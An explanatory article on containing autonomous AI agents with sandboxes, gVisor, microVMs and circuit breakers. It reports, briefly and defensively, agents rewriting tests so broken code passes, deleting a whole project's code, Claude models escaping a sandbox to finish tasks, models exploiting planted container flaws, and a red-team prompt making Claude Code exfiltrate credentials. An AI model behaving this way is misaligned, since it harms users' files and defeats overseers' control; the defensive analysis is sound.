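# Sandboxing and automatic circuit breakers for autonomous AI agents

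## How an agent acts, and the two ways to limit it automatically

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so the model can choose an action, see the result and choose again. Agents edit files, run commands and send messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching, and millions of programmers now use them. An agent's wrong command takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until someone acts on it. Two kinds of automatic control limit the damage. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks, processes and credentials the code inside can reach. A circuit breaker halts the agent when a measured condition holds, such as the agent repeating the same failed step too often.

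### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including running the loop, carrying out the model's requests and applying limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them for coding, and defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". The smallest of the eleven harnesses has a core of roughly 100 lines, and nine run the same basic cycle.

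*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the cycle, or issues a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

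The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts.

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file that contains its tests. The harness adds both to the context, the body of text from which the model works.
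3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second test run. All three tests pass.
4. The model replies with a sentence reporting the fix. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The model's output determines when the run ends. An operator can also set a bound, which is a fixed limit on turns, time, tokens or money. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that a loop without an effective bound can go on indefinitely. Test output, source files and web pages enter the model's context, the same stream of text as the user's request, so a stranger's words can influence what the agent does. When the context fills up in a long session, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out an instruction from the beginning.

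In step 1, the harness handles one line of text, the test command, but the program that command starts can do whatever the user's account permits. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a routine build command can set off a script inside a compromised third-party component, and that neither the user nor the agent can tell from the command what it will do to the files.

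### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, sorts the risks by origin. User misuse can be malicious or merely careless, as when someone tells the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. Outside attackers work through the files, tools and network connections the agent uses, often by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read.

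The user, the model, or outside text could each cause harm while the agent repairs auth.ts. The user might tell the agent to disable the tests. The model might rewrite the tests so that broken code passes. A downloaded file might contain a comment with instructions to send the project's passwords to a stranger.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents damaged, deleted or leaked files or had a flaw that would let them do so. In several, an agent changed a test's expected result instead of fixing the faulty code. In another, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all of the project's code. The model was a cause in 168 of the reports, 21 of which involved prompt injection. Public reports overrepresent surprising failures and the flaws that security researchers look for, so these counts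 are better evidence of the range of failures than of their frequency.

Training and instructions make a model less likely to misbehave, but they don't limit what it is able to do. In 38 of the reports, the model ignored an explicit instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the context during a long session, a problem that a better model alone would not fix. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer plain errors but also find more unexpected ways around restrictions.

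Good conduct offers even less protection when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that hid credential theft among routine tasks. In 25 repeat runs, the agent sent the credentials out 24 times. The model's own defence failed because it compares actions with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and on egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, would have stopped the theft.

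Models have become considerably better at resisting outside attackers. In one prompt injection benchmark, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later evaluation by the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models running with an extra layer of screening. However, the testers had optimised those attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the evaluation did not measure how well the newer models resist attacks tuned to them. Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents them from leaking from it in all of these cases.

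### Why a person's approval is not enough

The obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before it acts. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's consent to write, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the rate at 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, which means that people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up.

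A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are for harmless commands and should be approved. Two other findings from Anthropic are stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse when the question seems worth reading. But in a study Anthropic commissioned of 1,053 paid testers, one of the permission prompts showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

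The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote, auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) takes over the approvals. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Evidence from outside the company points the same way, though less decisively. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so a general loosening of standards does not explain the rise. The drop in comments makes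 habit the likelier explanation, but the agents' code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when time was short.

Frequent prompts also drive people to switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often mid-run, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets as a change in the form of oversight. Interrupting the agent still requires someone at the screen who can recognise that a run has gone wrong, and an agent working overnight has nobody there to do this.

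### What each control limits

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, treats control of the loop, isolation of the code and human approval as separate parts of a harness. The first two are easy to confuse because both restrain the agent automatically.

A sandbox could let the agent repairing auth.ts read and write files inside the project folder while blocking its access to the user's other files and the network. A container, which gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine, is one way to build such a boundary. A command to read the user's private keys would then fail, whether it came from the user, the model or a planted comment. The agent could still falsify the tests or erase the project, because those files are inside the folder. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that did more than they were asked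 while staying within the workspace they had been given. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% involved harm outside the project, and a sandbox around the project folder would have done little about the rest.

A circuit breaker limits how long the whole run continues and in what direction. It might halt the agent when the same test fails in the same way for the tenth time, or when the agent moves from the repair to redesigning the login system. Most such conditions need several steps of evidence, and by then some side effects, the changes that tool calls make outside the agent's own memory, have already occurred. A breaker that trips on the third deletion, for example, does not bring back the first two files. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the cases involved permanent loss. A sandbox can prevent such deletions by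 withholding the files, but it does not detect an agent that keeps repeating the same steps without progress.

### The circuit breaker in software engineering

The term "circuit breaker" comes from the electrical device, by way of large server systems. Michael Nygard popularised the software version in *Release It!* (2007), a book on keeping such systems running. He wanted to handle cases where one program sends a request to another over a network and gets no response. Programmers often made the calling program retry immediately. As Nygard explains in the slides for his talk *Failure Comes in Flavors*, faults tend to last for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry will almost certainly fail too. Retrying also ties up the caller and adds load to a service that is already failing, and the failure can spread from one system to the next.

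Nygard's circuit breaker sits between the caller and the service and has three states:

- **Closed.** Calls pass through. The breaker counts failures, and a success sets the count back to zero. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips.
- **Open.** Every call fails immediately, and the breaker does not contact the service at all.
- **Half-open.** After a cooling-off period the breaker lets one call through as a trial. If it succeeds, the breaker closes; if it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

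Much of this transfers to agents directly. A component outside the thing it monitors measures something simple, compares it with a threshold and cuts the connection without negotiating. Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) adds that the breaker should log every change of state, and that staff should be able to trip or reset it by hand. Both are sensible requirements for an agent as well. (A training method from 2024 bears the same name but is a different thing: Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, alter a model's internal representations so that it breaks off harmful outputs.)

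The failure signal transfers less well to agents. A remote call that times out has clearly failed, but when an agent falsifies a test, the reported result is success. To catch this, a breaker has to rely on an indirect measure of whether the run is still on course, so it can stop a run that was going properly (a false halt) or let a bad one continue (a missed halt).

The half-open state, in which the breaker allows a trial call after a timer expires, suits agents least. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains that the timer gives the failing system time to recover, and an overloaded server often does. Waiting does not improve an agent's context, however. If a planted instruction or a mistaken plan led the agent astray, the same text is still there an hour later, and the trial call would be a real action with side effects. An agent's breaker is therefore more like a household circuit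 breaker, which stays off until a person resets it.

Claude Code's auto mode includes a circuit breaker. When the classifier blocks an action, the harness returns the refusal to the model and tells it to look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the model and hands control to the user; if the agent is running unattended, it ends the process. The limit of three works like Nygard's counter, which resets after a success. His design has no equivalent of the session limit, which catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with enough harmless ones to keep the first count low. When a user is present, though, the breaker falls back on manual approval, the safeguard whose weakness led Anthropic to build auto mode.

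## Containers and user-space kernels

A container is a group of processes that sees only part of a machine but shares the machine's kernel with every other program on it. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and a program must go through it to reach files, memory or devices. Linux has no single container feature, so Docker and similar tools build containers from four kernel mechanisms, then fill them with files from an image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. Containers are therefore used both to restrict software and to ship it, and engineers disagree about how far to trust the restriction.

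### What each part restricts

Namespaces control which parts of the system a process can see. If the agent repairing auth.ts runs in a container, its file tree might include the project folder and system programs but not the user's private keys. Separate namespaces cover running processes, network connections and user accounts. A process can run as root, the account with full administrative control, inside the container but as an ordinary user outside it.

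The kernel uses control groups to track and limit the processor time, memory and number of processes in each group. It slows a group that has used up its processor time, kills a process when the group runs out of memory, and refuses to start new processes beyond the limit. As a result, a faulty test that keeps launching copies of itself fails without freezing the whole machine.

Capabilities and system-call filters restrict what a process can make the kernel do. Linux splits root's powers into about forty capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel, and a container tool can drop the ones a program does not need. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. Filters built with seccomp, a Linux feature, block the calls that their rules exclude.

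According to gVisor's *Introduction to gVisor security*, which presents an alternative approach, a system-call filter protects well only if operators restrict it to exactly the calls that one program needs. A filter general enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. Tailoring a filter to a coding agent is hard because the agent may run any compiler, test suite or script.

### One file read in a container

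Suppose the agent runs the project's tests, and the test program needs to read auth.ts.

1. The harness starts the test command inside the container. On the host, the machine that runs the container, this is one more process, with namespaces, a control group, a reduced set of capabilities and a filter attached.
2. The test program makes a system call to open auth.ts. The processor stops running the program's code and starts running the kernel's.
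3. The kernel applies the filter. The filter can check which call the program made but not which file it named, so in practice it lets file openings through.
4. The kernel looks up the name in the container's file tree and checks that the program's user account may read the file. A request for the private keys would fail here, because the tree contains no such file.
5. The program makes a second call to read the contents. The kernel fetches the data from the disk and copies it into the program's memory.

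The host's kernel does all the work from step 3 onwards and also serves every other container on the machine. If a flaw in its file-handling code lets a program take control of the kernel, the program also controls the namespaces, control groups and filters, which are parts of the kernel, and can reach the host and all the other containers. The gVisor project warns that a program confined by these mechanisms alone is "only one system call away from host compromise". Every container remains exposed until someone installs a corrected kernel, which protects them all at once.

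### Sandboxes on a developer's own computer

Many coding agents run on the programmer's own computer, alongside their keys and other projects. Full containers are awkward there because they need an image and take time to start. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) give start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for Docker, 30 for bubblewrap and similar launchers, and 6 for their own tool, also called Sandlock. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so the difference is noticeable if each command gets a fresh sandbox. A harness that keeps one container open for the whole session incurs the start-up delay only once.

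Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts a command inside new namespaces. It needs no container image because the command uses the computer's existing files, though the sandbox can hide some or make them read-only. Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, uses rules attached to the process instead of namespaces. The kernel checks each operation, such as opening a file or a network connection, against these rules. Both tools also restrict any program that the command starts, including a script that a routine build command runs without the user's knowledge.

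Anthropic used the two to build a sandbox for Claude Code. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each destination. Claude Code can therefore run most such commands without asking first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This suggests that most commands that used to need approval can work within the limits. The figure does not measure how much damage the limits prevent.

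According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under separate permission rules. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks access to those files. In a case like the phishing exercise of February 2026, the default file limits would not have protected the credentials, leaving the network limit as the only barrier.

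Commands also cannot write to some files inside the project folder, including the agent's settings and the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. A command that changed these files could loosen its own restrictions or add code that later runs outside the sandbox.

Two fallbacks weaken the boundary for convenience. Some tools do not work in the sandbox, so when a command fails there, the model can request to rerun it outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow this, but in the mode that bypasses prompts, the command runs without approval. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. Users and administrators can turn both fallbacks off.

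Fixed limits also suit agents poorly because an agent's needs change from one step to the next. Installing a software component requires network access, but the tests that follow usually do not. Sandlock lets the harness withdraw that access when the tests begin. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, and a supervising process handles only decisions that depend on what the program is doing. However, Sandlock does not use control groups, which Wang and Zheng concede offer stronger protection against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's resources. They also assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaw. Bubblewrap and Seatbelt depend on the same assumption because the sandboxed program still makes its system calls directly to that kernel.

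### The same file read through gVisor

gVisor, open-source software that originated at Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. It is a user-space kernel, which means that it runs as an ordinary program, without the host kernel's privileges, and answers most of the container's system calls itself. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements the file, memory, process and network functions of Linux. The developers wrote it in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, the largest class of security flaws in ordinary kernels.

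The test program's read of auth.ts now takes a different route.

1. The test program makes the same system call, but the host's kernel does not carry it out. A seccomp rule makes the kernel interrupt the program and hand control to gVisor, a method that gVisor's *Platform Guide* calls Systrap.
2. The Sentry looks up the name in its own file tree and checks the permissions.
3. Because auth.ts is in a folder on the host, the Sentry goes through the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more access. The operator decides in advance which host folders the sandbox can reach.
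4. The Sentry passes the contents to the program, which carries on as if Linux had answered.

The host's kernel still fetches the data from the disk, but it does so for gVisor, never directly for the test program. Some calls need nothing from the host. For example, when a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. The Sentry also runs under a strict filter of its own, which is practical because it is a single known program, whereas an agent could run any command.

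According to the gVisor project, an attacker trying to break out would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. Anthropic's experience supports this assessment. The company runs code from its claude.ai chat service in gVisor and describes it as dependable. In the company's most serious incident, the part that failed was a network proxy it had built itself.

Like any sandbox, gVisor does not protect files that the operator has given it access to. Programs in gVisor also still share the host's kernel to some extent. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), a study of how programs on one machine slow each other down, tested a program alongside up to seven others that competed with it for memory. Performance fell both in ordinary containers and in gVisor, where the programs contended for the same locks in the host's kernel. A program in a lightweight virtual machine,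 which has its own kernel, did not slow down.

### What gVisor costs

gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure calculation, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. The cost falls on system calls, so it is highest for programs that make many calls and do little work between them, such as a database answering small requests.

*Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (gVisor, 2021) reports timings for one of the simplest system calls, the request for a process number. The call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux. Under gVisor, it took 830 nanoseconds with a method that uses the processor's virtualization features and 6,249 nanoseconds with an older method called ptrace. The ptrace figure is now outdated, because gVisor's default is now a much faster method that also works without virtualization, which *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes.

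An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which hides some of the delay that sandboxing adds. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, puts the added time at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a model response. Reading files in sequence was 20 to 40% slower, which mattered little because the agents rarely had to wait for files. The slowdown would matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project, since it may read thousands of files.

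gVisor can also break programs. The Sentry never passes a system call through to the host, so a Linux feature that it lacks is unavailable to the program inside. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, measured how often this matters. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers ran 74,379 test cases, most of them drawn from real software projects, in both gVisor and ordinary containers. Ordinary containers gave the correct result in 86.78% of cases and gVisor in 85.18%. After the engineers had fixed the problems they found, gVisor reached 86.91%.

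One problem was a missing system call, which made 16 tests in a single project fail. Other failures were not gVisor bugs, although they looked like them. The build of an Android mail program often failed under gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs without it. Two parts of the build interfered with each other, and gVisor's slower system calls made this more likely.

The final result probably makes gVisor look slightly better than it is, because Tan and colleagues measured it on the same cases they had used to find the faults. Other software may run into other gaps. If a gap makes a test fail, an agent may mistake the failure for a fault in the code and start changing code that was correct.

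### A hardened configuration on Kubernetes

Companies that run agents on many servers often use Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers across those servers in units called pods. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a pod configuration for running code that an agent has written. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so none of the settings depends on the model behaving well.

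| Setting | What it is there to prevent |
|---|---|
| gVisor, or a lightweight virtual machine, as the runtime | The code attacking the host's kernel directly |
| No service account token in the pod | The code using a Kubernetes credential to give the cluster orders |
| A user account other than root | The code starting with administrator rights inside the container |
| No privilege escalation | A program gaining more rights than the process that started it |
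| All capabilities dropped | The code using any of root's separate powers, such as changing network settings |
| The default system-call filter | The code making risky calls that ordinary programs rarely need |
| A read-only root file system | The code altering the container's own programs |
| Limits of one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage | One sandbox starving the others on the machine |
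| An image identified by its digest, a fingerprint of its contents | Someone substituting a different image under the same name |
| A temporary workspace that Kubernetes deletes with the pod | Files from one session influencing the next |

The operator backs up these settings by applying the "restricted" Pod Security Standard, a set of rules, to the Kubernetes namespaces that hold agents and their sandboxes. (These namespaces are parts of the cluster and are unrelated to the kernel's namespaces.) Kubernetes then refuses to start any pod there that requests full privileges, the host's kernel namespaces or direct access to the host's folders. The listing does not limit the number of processes. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a similar container for a single developer's machine, with a limit of 200 processes.

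Some of the settings protect against the same risks. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) run an agent as root inside gVisor and point out that this does not give it root power over the host. With gVisor in place, a non-root account mainly protects the inside of the sandbox, but it matters much more if a configuration error leaves the pod in an ordinary container.

Such an error is easy to miss. In the instructions for Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, a project for running agents in isolated pods, users verify gVisor by reading the runtime's name from the pod's settings, which shows only what the operator requested. The gVisor project suggests a more direct test, printing the kernel log from inside the sandbox. The log comes from the kernel that is actually handling the program's calls, and gVisor's is easy to recognize because its developers filled it with jokes.

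The work also depends on the cloud provider. Google's Kubernetes service offers gVisor ready-made, and Microsoft's offers pods in lightweight virtual machines. Amazon's has no managed equivalent, so customers must install and update the isolation software themselves. Podala Narasimha derives the configuration from a list of threats and reports no measurements, so how well the settings work together is untested.

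### Security boundary or packaging tool?

Engineers who regard a container as packaging assume that the code inside is hostile and may exploit a flaw in the kernel. Containers share the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha writes that a single vulnerability is enough for an escape. The container still packages the files, but gVisor or a virtual machine has to provide the protection. Winninger takes a similar view and uses containers only when the agent needs the graphics processor, which is difficult to share with a virtual machine.

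Engineers who accept a container as a boundary are guarding against a different threat, in which mistakes, overeager behaviour or planted instructions lead the agent to run ordinary commands. These commands cannot touch a folder that is missing from the container's file tree. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains agents. The system uses containers for most software-engineering tasks and keeps lightweight virtual machines for security-sensitive work, because the virtual machines take more memory and start more slowly.

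Both answers are correct for the threat they assume, but the second depends on the agent not attacking the boundary itself, which is becoming harder to assume. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a 2026 benchmark by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, showed that language models could identify and exploit vulnerabilities that the researchers had added to container sandboxes. Because the researchers planted the flaws, the result does not measure how often a model would escape from a well-configured container on an up-to-date kernel. It does mean that a container with a known weakness is a poor boundary for a capable agent, even one that nobody has hijacked.

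The damage from an escape also depends on who else uses the machine. An escape on a programmer's laptop exposes one person's files and accounts, while an escape on a shared server can expose every customer whose code runs on the same kernel. Anthropic's choices reflect this difference. Claude Code's sandbox on the user's computer relies on that computer's kernel, but claude.ai runs code in gVisor because it has to protect customers from one another.

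## Lightweight virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one but has its own operating system and kernel. Programs inside it send their system calls to that kernel instead of the host's. Cloud companies have long used virtual machines to keep customers apart, but an ordinary one can take seconds to start and needs considerable memory before it does any work. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, imitates much less hardware and starts in a fraction of a second. Several products now use microVMs to confine agents. In 2026, a language model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine in a test, and security researchers have since disagreed about how far to trust virtual machines.

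### The guest kernel, the hypervisor and the monitor

The operating system inside a virtual machine, called the guest, runs directly on the processor, in a special mode that modern processors provide to keep the guest within its own share of memory. The hypervisor is the software that controls this mode. On Linux it is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. The virtual machine monitor is a separate program that runs on the host as an ordinary process. It sets up the virtual machine and emulates devices, meaning it imitates the disks, network cards and other hardware that the guest's kernel uses.

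Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts works in a virtual machine, with a copy of the project on the machine's virtual disk. The test program's read of the file takes this route:

1. The test program makes a system call to open auth.ts. The guest kernel looks up the name and checks the permissions, and the host takes no part.
2. If the guest kernel has read the file recently, it still has the contents in memory and passes them to the program. Otherwise it needs the disk.
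3. The guest kernel writes a request for a numbered block of data into memory that it shares with the monitor, then signals that a request is waiting.
4. KVM alerts the monitor, which reads the block from a large file on the host that serves as the machine's disk.
5. The monitor puts the data into the shared memory and signals back. The guest kernel hands the contents to the program.

A typical Linux installation needs 224 system calls, and in an ordinary container all of them reach the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, they go to the guest kernel, which the design treats as untrusted. A program that takes over the guest kernel controls the virtual machine, but it needs another flaw in the virtual machine monitor, KVM or the processor to reach the host. The guest kernel can also offer every Linux feature without weakening the boundary, whereas gVisor supports only the features its developers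 have reimplemented.

The emulated devices are the weak point. The code for each device reads data the guest has written, and a hostile guest can write anything. A mistake in that code may let the guest take control of the monitor, which runs on the host. QEMU, the best-known general-purpose monitor, can emulate more than 40 devices, including sound and video hardware, and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Any one virtual machine uses only part of that code, so the total is only a rough guide to the risk. Leaving a device out of the monitor removes the risk from flaws in that device's code.

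### Firecracker

Amazon built Firecracker, an open-source virtual machine monitor, for Lambda, a cloud service that runs short programs for many customers on the same servers. Lambda had used ordinary virtual machines, but these could not support the faster scaling that customers wanted, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020). *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains the design and compares it with QEMU.

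Firecracker keeps KVM and replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. It emulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It has no display or USB and cannot start Windows. The guest gets a virtual disk but no direct access to folders on the host, because file systems are large, complex programs that an attacker could probe.

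A companion program called the jailer confines the monitor. Before the guest starts, the jailer puts the monitor into separate namespaces, removes its privileges and limits it to 24 system calls and a short list of device commands. A guest that takes over the monitor is therefore still in a sandbox, although this sandbox depends on the host's kernel, as any container does.

Firecracker starts a microVM and reaches the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds. When Agache and colleagues tested 500 consecutive starts, a Firecracker process they had configured in advance started about twice as fast as QEMU. Much of the speed comes from the guest kernel, which they stripped of almost all drivers. Ubuntu's standard kernel took an extra 900 milliseconds in the same set-up, so an operator who runs an ordinary Linux system in Firecracker will not get the advertised start-up time.

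The monitor added about 3 MB of memory per machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. These figures exclude the memory the guest uses. An agent that compiles a large project might need several gigabytes, which makes the difference between the two monitors trivial. The difference matters much more to a service that runs thousands of small machines on one server.

*firecracker vs cloud hypervisor*, a comparison by the cloud company Northflank, still lists a start-up time of 125 milliseconds and an overhead below 5 MB for Firecracker. Some of the 2020 paper's other results may be out of date. At the time, a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, and its network connection ran at about a third of the host's speed. Agache and colleagues expected to fix the disk limit.

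Virtual machines on one server also share its processor, and an attacker in one can sometimes infer another's data from tiny differences in timing. Amazon turns off a processor feature that makes this easier, although this slows the server somewhat, and recommends that others who run untrusted customers' code on shared servers do the same. The risk is much smaller on a laptop with a single user.

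### Kata Containers and general-purpose machines

Kata Containers is open-source software that lets companies keep their container tools but run each workload in a virtual machine. It relies on a separate virtual machine monitor, so its speed and safety depend largely on which monitor the operator chooses. Northflank uses it with Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor that shares much of its code with Firecracker but can also run Windows.

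| | Firecracker | Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor | General-purpose machine with QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the host's kernel? | No | No | No |
| Start-up | Under 125 ms | Under 100 ms for the virtual machine, before any work by Kata itself | About twice as long as a pre-configured Firecracker, given the same stripped kernel; often seconds with a full operating system |
| Memory used by the monitor | About 3 MB | About 13 MB | About 131 MB |
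| What an attacker in the guest can still probe | KVM, the processor and a monitor with a handful of devices | KVM, the processor, a somewhat larger monitor and Kata's connecting software | KVM, the processor and a monitor with up to 40 or more devices |

The last column describes QEMU as people commonly use it. According to QEMU's *‘microvm’ virtual platform (microvm)*, operators can also select a reduced machine type, although its default settings still include some older devices for compatibility. The number of devices thus depends on both the monitor and its configuration.

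### Virtual machines on the user's own computer

Firecracker needs Linux and KVM, but many programmers use coding agents on a Mac or Windows computer. According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), the company therefore wrote a new monitor for Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent session in its own microVM. The monitor uses each operating system's built-in hypervisor.

Docker also chose virtual machines because coding agents often need to build and start their own containers. An agent inside a container can do this only with extra privileges on the host, which undo much of the isolation, or with a complicated nested setup. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent its own microVM, where it has root and a private copy of Docker's container software. The design does not try to restrict the agent inside the microVM, because installing software and starting containers are part of the agent's job.

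Docker advertises fast starts and claims that its design involves no trade-off, but it publishes no start-up times for its sandboxes. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a user's account on the company's blog, warns readers not to apply Firecracker's figures to them. The user built the same website in 1 minute 45 seconds on the host computer and 1 minute 29 seconds in a sandbox's microVM, a difference the user attributes to chance. One build is weak evidence, but it suggests that the virtual machine does not slow long tasks dramatically. Start-up delays would add up for someone who creates dozens of sandboxes a minute. The user also spent half an hour on an error that occurred only in the sandbox, because one component was designed for memory blocks of a different size.

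Programmers face bigger obstacles to using sandboxes than speed, according to a small survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026). Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 never had. Most of those 35 had not considered it. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were about network connections and having to set up tools and logins again, with eight each, followed by file sharing with seven. Four complained about speed. A third of the 68 worked in security, so sandbox use is probably less common among programmers in general.

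Prasakis built SideKernel, a prototype microVM sandbox for Macs, to remove these obstacles. A single command starts a new machine with the current folder attached, and the user can save installed software for the next session. When a program in the sandbox opens a network port, for instance to show a test version of a website, SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the host. The agent's login credentials stay on the host, where a proxy adds them to requests to the model's provider.

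Prasakis then compared five sandboxes by testing each for 23 built-in features, such as a way to paste an image into the agent's session.

| | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setting up the environment (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, each | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

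The scores measure convenience, and Prasakis did not time the start-up or attack the sandboxes. SideKernel has had no formal security review. Its developer also designed and scored the tests, basing them on the complaints that SideKernel was meant to address. Some of the convenient features weaken security. For example, automatic port forwarding would let a hostile agent offer a malicious service on the user's computer. SideKernel can block all network traffic except to the model's provider, but the user cannot add other permitted destinations.

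Both products share the user's project folder with the guest, so the agent's edits appear on the host at once. A shared folder differs from the disk in the auth.ts example, and Firecracker avoids shared folders for security reasons. The monitor must handle requests to open, rename and delete real files, which takes more code than reading numbered blocks. As with any sandbox, the shared files remain exposed to the agent.

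### The agent loop inside or outside the machine

When an agent uses a virtual machine, the commands it runs and the programs they start clearly belong inside, but the designer can put the harness inside or outside. Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work on the user's computer.

Most Cowork users are not programmers, and Anthropic did not want the product's safety to depend on their ability to judge a shell command, so it chose a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The guest can access the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude settings, but no other host files. Users can share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion blocked. Credentials stay in the host's password store. Two of the machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained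 root access inside the virtual machine.

In Cowork's first version, the harness also ran inside the guest. The advantage was that nothing on the host had the authority to make an exception. The design had no equivalent of Claude Code's fallback of rerunning a command outside the sandbox, which a planted instruction or a tired user can trigger.

Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine was unreliable. If the machine failed to start, the harness did not start either, and the user was left with a frozen product and no explanation of the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the guest. The agent can now respond when the machine crashes and help the user fix it.

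Anthropic says that the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations the agent's code can reach. That is reasonable for code that runs in the guest. But the harness now runs on the host while handling text from the model and from untrusted files, so a flaw in it would be more serious than before. The arrangement also depends on the harness being unable to run the model's commands outside the virtual machine.

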